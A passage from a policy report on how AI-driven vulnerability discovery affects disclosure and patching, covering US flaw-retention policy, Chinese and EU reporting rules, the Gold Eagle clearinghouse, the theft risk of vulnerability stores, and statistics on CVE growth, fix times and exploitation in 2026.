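Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, wrote that the government might need to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). A hostile spy service or a ransomware gang won't obey a court order to hand over its messages. Breaking into one suspect's phone through an existing flaw also does less damage than making every phone maker weaken its encryption.

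The agencies also point out that other countries will keep the flaws they find secret even if the US discloses its own. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically told vendors about more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it, and the undisclosed flaws may include the most dangerous ones.

AI weakens this case somewhat. Agencies used to justify keeping a flaw partly by arguing that nobody else could find or use it, an idea they called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". That is harder to believe when anyone can download a capable model. Ofonagoro (2026) warns in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery could leave governments with fewer flaws to use. But if agencies can find replacements just as fast, they lose less by disclosing any one flaw, because the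 answer to the charter's question about alternatives will more often be "yes".

The agencies could reply that software contains so many flaws that fixing one hardly slows an attacker down. This is an old dispute. If serious flaws are rare, each disclosure removes a real share of what attackers can use, but if they are almost limitless, disclosure gives up a valuable tool for very little security. The number of flaws models have found suggests that flaws are plentiful in software as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one product has many like the one in the router, which lets a stranger take full control of the device over the internet.

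Before asking to keep a flaw secret, an agency could at least test its claim that no one else knows about it. It could run freely available models on the same code and disclose the flaw if any of them finds it. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the flaw is still unknown to others. If a model finds a flaw once in 1,000 runs, 100 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of finding it. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger model comes out.

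It seems justifiable to me for governments to keep a few flaws for specific and important targets, but not to keep one for a full year without reviewing the decision. If half of flaws are rediscovered within a year, there is about a one in six chance that somebody else will find a given flaw within 90 days, so a review every three months would be much safer.

### What China and the EU require companies to report

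China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on September 1, 2021. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024, but its reporting duties did not begin until September 11, 2026. The two sets of rules differ most in what triggers a report.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that provide software or hardware products in China | Manufacturers whose digital products are on the EU market |
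| Trigger | The company learns of a vulnerability in its product | The company learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product |
| Time limit | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Recipient | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
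| Open source | No general exemption; the company must also alert the supplier of a flawed component | Volunteers outside commercial activity are exempt; foundations that support commercial open source have lighter duties and face no fines |

The EU's duty also covers severe security incidents that affect a product, with a different schedule for the final report.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes a photo app that contains the image library, and it learns of the oversized-picture flaw before anyone has exploited it. Under the Chinese rules, the company has to alert the volunteer immediately and tell the ministry within two days. A company in Berlin with the same app has to report to the EU only once it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw in its product without permission, and it then has 24 hours to do so. The volunteer, who sells nothing, has no duty to report in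 the EU.

An AI company that finds the flaw in someone else's code doesn't have to report it under the EU rule either, because it isn't the manufacturer. But the Chinese rule can affect an embargo on the flaw. If the volunteer warns several Linux distributions in advance and one belongs to a Chinese company, that company may have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days. A finder arranging an embargo should ask each recipient whether it has such a duty. Leaving out Chinese distributions would better protect the secret, but their users would get the fix late.

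China also restricts finders. They generally can't publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they can't give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore report the flaw to the volunteer, wherever the volunteer lives, but probably not to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The ministry takes its role seriously, as the Log4Shell case showed in 2021. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed normal coordinated disclosure by reporting the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected library, Log4j. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

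The text of the Chinese rule doesn't provide for using the reports in attacks, and the suspicion that they are used this way rests on indirect evidence. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the new reporting rule. The timing fits, but those groups could also have found or bought more flaws themselves.

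There is little sign that China tightened its rules in response to the new models. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Chinese companies published more of their own vulnerabilities and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. Stricter secrecy should have lowered both numbers.

The EU trigger covers flaws that attackers already know, so a report reveals less that is new. Even so, more than 50 security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that many governments would learn of flaws before a fix existed, and that some might misuse them. The final law lets authorities delay passing a report on to other countries in exceptional cases. The first notices also need only general information, so a company can meet its deadline without sending a working exploit.

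### Gold Eagle

The US has no comparable general duty for companies to report unfixed flaws. It relies on voluntary cooperation, and its main program for this since July 2026 has been Gold Eagle. The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, validate flaws, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director are consulted on it.

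The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle on July 14 and said, without giving figures, that the program had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the program coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, and that the administration had not said who would run it day to day.

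CISA gave a clearer account a month later, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, summarizes. A report would travel roughly like this:

1. An AI company, infrastructure operator or agency chooses to submit what it has found.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and removes duplicates.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC built at Carnegie Mellon University.
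4. Coordinators use VINCE to contact the vendor or maintainer and arrange the fix and publication.

Officials also told The Record that a team of industry and government engineers would help set priorities and fix flaws. In July they were still building a way to send information to those who need it without leaks.

CISA is also replacing the platform. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gives September 17, 2026 as the launch date for the new one, VINCE-NT. After November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to submit it there, though CERT/CC still accepts reports through the older system.

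Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports and merges duplicates before they reach maintainers. But in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she says CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts. If Gold Eagle passed on 1,000 reports a month and each took an analyst three hours, that would be 3,000 hours of work a month, or about 20 full-time people. Without them, the reports would wait with the government instead of with the maintainers.

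Gold Eagle also can't coordinate researchers around the world who don't take part, and they will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by Moussouris, adds that no central body can set one order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that secures AI-written code, sees no need for the program and would rather restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost.

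Dan Lorenc, whose company runs the competing Athena effort, expects finders to go to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. Gold Eagle would suit the router flaw, because the government could warn internet providers and help them block attacks while the manufacturer works on a fix. The image library doesn't need that help if the volunteer answers email.

Companies may hesitate to submit even important flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that a 2015 law can protect companies from lawsuits and public-records requests when they share threat information with the government. As of July, the law was authorized only through September 30, 2026, and an official told The Record that the program would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed. A company needs to check that the law is in force and that a report sent through a university's platform qualifies.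 In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said that uncertainty about protection could discourage reports of flaws that have no fix yet.

No public results seem to have appeared since Gold Eagle's launch. Moussouris recommends measuring the share of flaws repaired, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, before and after a program starts. Gold Eagle could publish those numbers without identifying any flaws. Until it does, there is no good way to tell whether the program saves maintainers work.

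### If someone steals the store

Reports of unfixed flaws are valuable to attackers, who have stolen them before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read roughly 185 private entries in its bug tracker, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Most of those vulnerabilities already had fixes when the intruder read about them, but the intruder apparently used at least one to attack Firefox users.

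The NSA's losses did far more harm. The tools that the Shadow Brokers published included EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, before the tool became public. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the charter that November to concern over such losses.

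A central store doesn't necessarily increase the number of flaws stolen. Imagine 3,000 flaws spread evenly over 100 projects, each with a 5% yearly chance of a break-in. On average, thieves would steal 150 flaws a year, and some theft is almost certain. If all 3,000 sat in one store with the same 5% chance, the average would still be 150, but a single break-in would expose all of them. A team of professionals may also guard one store better than 100 volunteers guard their mailboxes.

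But Gold Eagle doesn't replace those mailboxes. The finder and the maintainer keep their copies, and the clearinghouse adds another, so the risk goes up. Moussouris also expects a large store to attract more skilled attackers, since they could get everything from one break-in. She notes that CISA's own cloud access keys sat in a public code repository for six months.

Private efforts that pool unfixed flaws, such as Athena and Akrites, create the same danger. The main platform for Akrites is also based on VINCE, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If VINCE has a serious flaw, a thief might be able to use it to break into more than one store of unfixed flaws. An AI model could find such a flaw as easily as any other, so the people who run these platforms should scan VINCE before they put unfixed flaws in them.

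A government clearinghouse could also store less about each flaw. Coordinators need the product's name, the severity and the dates to manage a case, but only the people who check or fix the flaw need the proof of concept. The finder could encrypt that part so that only the maintainer and one assigned analyst can open it. Once the analyst has confirmed the flaw, the clearinghouse could delete its copy. Faster fixes also help, because cutting the average wait for a fix from three months to one leaves a third as many unfixed flaws whose details could be stolen.

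Even if nobody steals the reports from a defensive store, the government might use them for an attack itself. The published documents don't provide for such use, but neither the executive order nor the launch announcement rules it out. The order calls for consulting the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA also runs the secretariat for equities reviews. The Department of War sponsors the university institute that operates CERT/CC. The law firm K&L Gates points out that the institute owes its sponsor full disclosure of its affairs, and raises this as a question about confidentiality. A company deciding whether to submit a report could reasonably want to know whether the NSA can browse submissions, though these facts don't establish that it can.

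The government could settle the question with a short public rule. Gold Eagle would send each valid report to the maintainer within a fixed time, perhaps seven days. No agency could use a submitted flaw for its own operations or ask Gold Eagle to hold back the report, and an inspector general would check the access logs. An agency that had already found the same flaw would have to disclose it too, since an outside report is proof that others can find it. The NSA would lose some flaws it wanted to keep, but a voluntary program can't collect many reports if companies suspect spies will read them first.

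## What has happened to fixing and attacks so far

The US clearinghouse has yet to publish results, but CVE records, security advisories and lists of known attacks offer early evidence of how fixing and attacks have changed. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues compared about ten years of these records and found far more published flaws than before, but little change in how quickly vendors fix them or attackers use them.

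### More records, and more serious ones

From January to October 2026, 89,749 CVE records were published, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Two thirds of the increase came from six of the largest issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, after growing by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programs, rose by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. That would be good news, because owners can fix the flaws they find.

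It is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, or between 2.4% and 2.8% of each quarter's records. The true share must be higher, because most records don't mention any tool and fewer than half name a finder. When VulnCheck searched the records in April for flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators, it found 40 and could tie only one directly to Project Glasswing. Some of the growth may also come from better record-keeping. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) mentions that VulnCheck, one of the six issuers, expanded its issuing of CVE records during the first half of the year.

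The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. At those rates, about 9,500 serious flaws became public in October, compared with about 1,800 in an average month of 2025. The share also grew when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers fixed at its 2025 level, so a change in that mix doesn't explain the rise. But the share had been growing since 2023, before AI models found many flaws, and records that name an AI system were rated no more severe than others from the same issuers.

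### Firms with early access and firms without

Mosk estimated how many flaws companies would have published anyway by comparing 13 organizations that got early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. The 13 are Glasswing's 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May 2026.

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 20 published flaws a month to 48 after the launch, while a Chinese firm goes from 5 to 6. The first count grew by a factor of 2.4 and the second by 1.2. If the Glasswing firm would otherwise have grown by 1.2 as well, early access accounts for the remaining factor of 2. Mosk made this comparison for all 280 firms at once, from October 2025 to September 2026, with the equation

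log(1 + N) = *a* + *m* + β · G

N is how many flaws in a firm's products became public in a given month. The term *a* has a separate value for each firm to account for lasting differences, such as size, and *m* has a separate value for each month to account for whatever affects all firms at once. G is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that came with access.

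Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws a month for the average Glasswing firm. The raw increase was larger, from 29 a month to 116, but most of it came from Google and Microsoft, and the equation weights every firm's proportional growth equally. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so trivial flaws don't explain the increase. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. As a check, Mosk tested a pretend launch one year earlier and found no effect.

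The estimate is much weaker when the comparison group is more similar to the Glasswing firms. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by 0.339 log points, or about 40%, with an uncertainty range from roughly no effect to a doubling. This comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations on June 2 and didn't name them. The short window probably accounts for part of the gap between the two estimates, since even against the Chinese firms the effect was only 0.24 log points in the first month and 0.52 in the second, and it grew later.

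Among the other large firms, Oracle published many more flaws without being a launch partner. It went from about 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, then to 719 from June to September. It may have gained access to Mythos Preview in June or used other models.

The Chinese comparison has further problems. Since September 2025, Chinese firms have been barred from all of Anthropic's models, including the public ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and when Mosk allows for a separate effect from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. Even this doesn't fully separate the two effects, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Chinese firms also publish under different rules, are mostly smaller, and can search for vulnerabilities with Chinese models.

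The 120% estimate may also be too high because one issuer's records of flaws in Chinese products fell sharply. VulDB, an independent issuer that handles many of these flaws, issued 172 such records in April but only 18 in July. The drop seems unrelated to Glasswing, but it makes the Glasswing firms' growth look larger by comparison. Early access probably did lead to more disclosures, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the estimate makes it seem.

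Outside researchers also responded to the launch. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024 and didn't work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers who had never worked on that code. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they seem to have moved to other code rather than stopped looking.

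Part of this shift may have happened anyway, because these researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already declining in 2025. The drop is also small, at about one flaw per person every two years among the researchers most focused on that code. But if the pattern is real, firms and projects without the best models will get more reports from people who used to search Google's or Microsoft's code. Users of those firms' and projects' software may benefit, but only if someone has time to handle the reports.

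### Why fixing looks normal

The Zero Day Initiative publishes the date it reported each flaw and the date the vendor released a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time between the two was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026 (Lbath et al.). In the latest quarter it rose to 148 days, past the program's 120-day deadline. That quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the jump may be chance. But a vendor that took 148 days and released its fix in October must have received the report in May or early June, when the flood was growing quickly.

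Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took only 16 to 26 days.

Mosk didn't detect a slowdown among the Glasswing firms either, when comparing their repair times with those of other vendors on 658 flaws from the Zero Day Initiative. The data rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also kept up with published flaws in the Glasswing firms' software, and their median time to ship a fix stayed at one day.

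These results seem to conflict with the backlog in open source, where maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of Anthropic's reports by November. Most of the conflict disappears because the studies could include repair times only for flaws that had been fixed. For example, a project might receive 100 reports in the spring and fix 80 of them, with a median repair time of 40 days. In the autumn it might receive 400 and fix 120, again with a median of 40 days. It would have made 50% more fixes at the same speed, but left 280 of the autumn reports unfixed, compared with 20 from the spring.

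Mosk acknowledges that the data cover only flaws that firms have fixed and disclosed. This gap is worst for recent reports. A flaw reported in June 2026 and still unfixed at the end of October is missing from the June repair times, so June repairs look faster than they were. This happens to all vendors, and it distorts Mosk's comparison only if the Glasswing firms left more reports unfixed than the others did.

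The organizations differ too. Google, Microsoft and Apple pay security teams, and many of the flaws their models find are in code those teams control. The Zero Day Initiative also reports mainly to vendors, and none of the advisories in the sample credits an AI system. The sample can therefore show whether the flood is slowing work on other people's reports, but not how quickly vendors fix flaws found by AI.

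Even the well-staffed firms may have a backlog that outsiders can't see. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, most of them still unpublished. The 13 firms' combined disclosures rose by about 1,100 a month, so in six months they published some 6,700 more flaws, of all severities, than they would have at the old pace. They may have worked through much of the first batch, but they have presumably kept searching, and none of these sources includes a count of the findings now waiting.

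### Attacks have not kept pace with disclosures

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous half-year, but the number of CVE records grew by 45%, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, similar to the counts for 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were about as likely to be exploited as any others.

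Mosk found a sharper fall at the Glasswing firms. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, the share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk attributes this to dilution rather than to fewer attacks. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If firms publish 2,800 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5%, but users face as many attacks as before.

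Each month, both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms had about six or seven newly published flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication. The data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The comparison with Chinese firms rests on especially little data, since only eight of their flaws were known to have been exploited within three months. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear late, a median of 175 days after publication.

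Early discovery may still prevent attacks later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a benefit would take time to appear. The Glasswing firms also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

The sources disagree about whether attacks are getting faster:

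| Source | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, analyzed by Lbath and colleagues | Median from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited on or before the day of the CVE record | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
| Garrity | Median from CVE record to first known attack, for flaws of any age | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in early 2026 |
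| Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues | Mean from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |

The first two VulnCheck percentages come from the company's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Rapid7 (2026), another security company, also saw attackers speeding up. It counted 146 exploited flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

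Much of the disagreement comes from what each measure counts. The median from CISA's list leaves out any flaw listed more than 90 days after its record, so it would miss a change among slower attacks. Garrity's median includes very old flaws, so it falls when attackers start exploiting fewer of them, even if they don't attack new flaws any sooner. Mandiant uses a mean, which a few long-running zero-day attacks can pull below zero. For example, if one flaw is first attacked 100 days before its patch and four others are first attacked 2, 3, 4 and 5 days after theirs, the median is 3 days after the patch and the mean is about 17 days before it. Most of the decline in Mandiant's mean happened before AI systems were finding real vulnerabilities, and Rapid7's figures predate Mythos Preview.

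Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change. Defenders may have absorbed more flaws at the old pace, or attackers may not yet be using the new models widely, or may be using them in ways the lists don't capture. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they also end too early. The timing data from CISA's list cover flaws published up to mid-July 2026 and Garrity's counts stop in June, but the open-weight model GLM 5.3 didn't come out until August. In a later test that Lbath and colleagues cite, it developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each release came out. So the records so far are mostly about attackers who didn't have such a model.

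### Whether the surge will end

Some practitioners expect the flood to recede once models have searched the existing code. Linus Torvalds is fairly optimistic too. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* quotes him describing AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" that leaves the code better. Others think that fixing flaws one at a time will never catch up, because software contains so many and programmers steadily add more.

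Researchers debated whether software runs out of vulnerabilities long before language models, and Lbath and colleagues summarize the older evidence. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that mature software was running out. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline in the OpenBSD operating system, after years of audits. Both results could be right, because a project may need a long, thorough search before its supply of flaws shrinks noticeably, and few projects had been searched that way before 2026.

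Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes a test of whether the tools have found nearly all the old flaws in a program. If they have, newly found flaws should be recent, so the average age of reported vulnerabilities should fall toward zero, as should the number of bug fixes. In April, neither had begun to fall for curl, though Stenberg warns that one project is weak evidence.

The broader data from later in the year also show no sign that old flaws are running out. From July to October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many serious flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of the increase came from the overall rise in reports, but old flaws' share of the flaws whose age is known also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the kernel, the age is known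 for only 2–3% of records, so the pattern in other software could be quite different.

Reports of old flaws would also surge early in a clean-up that eventually succeeds. If a program contains 1,000 old flaws and a new model can find 300 of them in its first year, reports will jump before they decline. The 2026 data show that the search is far from finished, but we can't tell from them whether it ever will be.

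Even in the hopeful forecast, the decline could be long. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario, based partly on what happened after earlier search methods arrived, in which AI-credited discoveries peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. If all CVE records peaked at October's level and then fell at that rate, they would take 21 to 50 months to return to the 2025 average. Maintainers would need extra help for roughly two to four years, and longer if the peak is still ahead.

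In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that teams should instead use each flaw to find and remove a whole class of flaws. He once helped a team whose old web application built every database query by pasting in text from users, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The team wrote one safe function, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check to reject any other method. In a week or two, they had removed thousands of vulnerabilities, and programmers couldn't reintroduce them.

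The volunteer with the image library could do the same on a small scale. One function could safely calculate the memory a picture needs, and an automatic test could reject any other code that multiplies width by height. That would take longer than the three-line fix, but it would also protect code written later for new picture formats.

How much this helps depends on the software. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as Google wrote more code in languages that prevent them, according to Google figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. For curl, by contrast, Stenberg calculates that such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. Gaynor concedes that a large repair can delay individual fixes, which is painful for a team that is already behind.

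The surge will probably fade first in code that changes slowly and many people repeatedly search for flaws. It could last much longer in projects that add code quickly or that nobody maintains. Removing whole classes of flaws seems worthwhile because it reduces the work whether few or many flaws remain.

### How to tell whether handling works

Several measures would show whether maintainers and users are keeping up, but each can give a false impression.

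| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all serious reports fixed within 90 days | Rises | Finders can raise it by reporting only easy flaws; unannounced fixes lower it |
| Number of serious reports still unfixed | Falls | It also falls if finders hold reports back or maintainers close them unread |
| Median time from report to fix | Falls | It leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed |
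| Share of fixes that need a second patch | Falls | Many incomplete fixes go unnoticed |
| Time until 90% of machines have the fix | Falls | Internet scans miss internal machines, and version numbers can hide backported fixes |
| Number of flaws exploited each month | Falls | Evidence arrives late, and better monitoring raises the count |
| Average age of newly found flaws | Falls | New code full of flaws lowers it too |
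| Overlap between independent searches | Rises | Two teams with the same model find the same easy flaws |

The last measure can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and a second team finds 80, of which 20 are the same. The first team found a quarter of the second team's flaws, so its 100 flaws may be about a quarter of the total, which would then be about 400. The teams found 160 different flaws, so about 240 would remain. Teams that use similar models will find more of the same flaws than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is better if the teams use different models, or if one of them uses a fuzzer.

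The most useful figure companies could add to what they publish now would be the share of reports fixed within 90 days. Finders should group reports by the month they sent them, count every report in the group, and publish the result 90 days after the month ends. Anthropic and the Patch the Planet program could do this without naming any flaws. They would also need to keep their definitions the same, because a change like curl's stricter bar for low severity can shift the results by itself.

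For attacks, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the share of flaws exploited, which can fall just because more flaws are reported. Much of the evidence of exploitation arrives late, so the number needs at least six months to settle before it can be compared with earlier periods. If attacks stay flat while the backlog of unfixed serious reports grows, attackers may not have got to those flaws yet.

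Users may have the most to gain from installing patches. In 2025, organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to a Verizon report that Lbath and colleagues cite. For most of the rest, a faster patch from the maintainer would have helped only if the organization had installed it.
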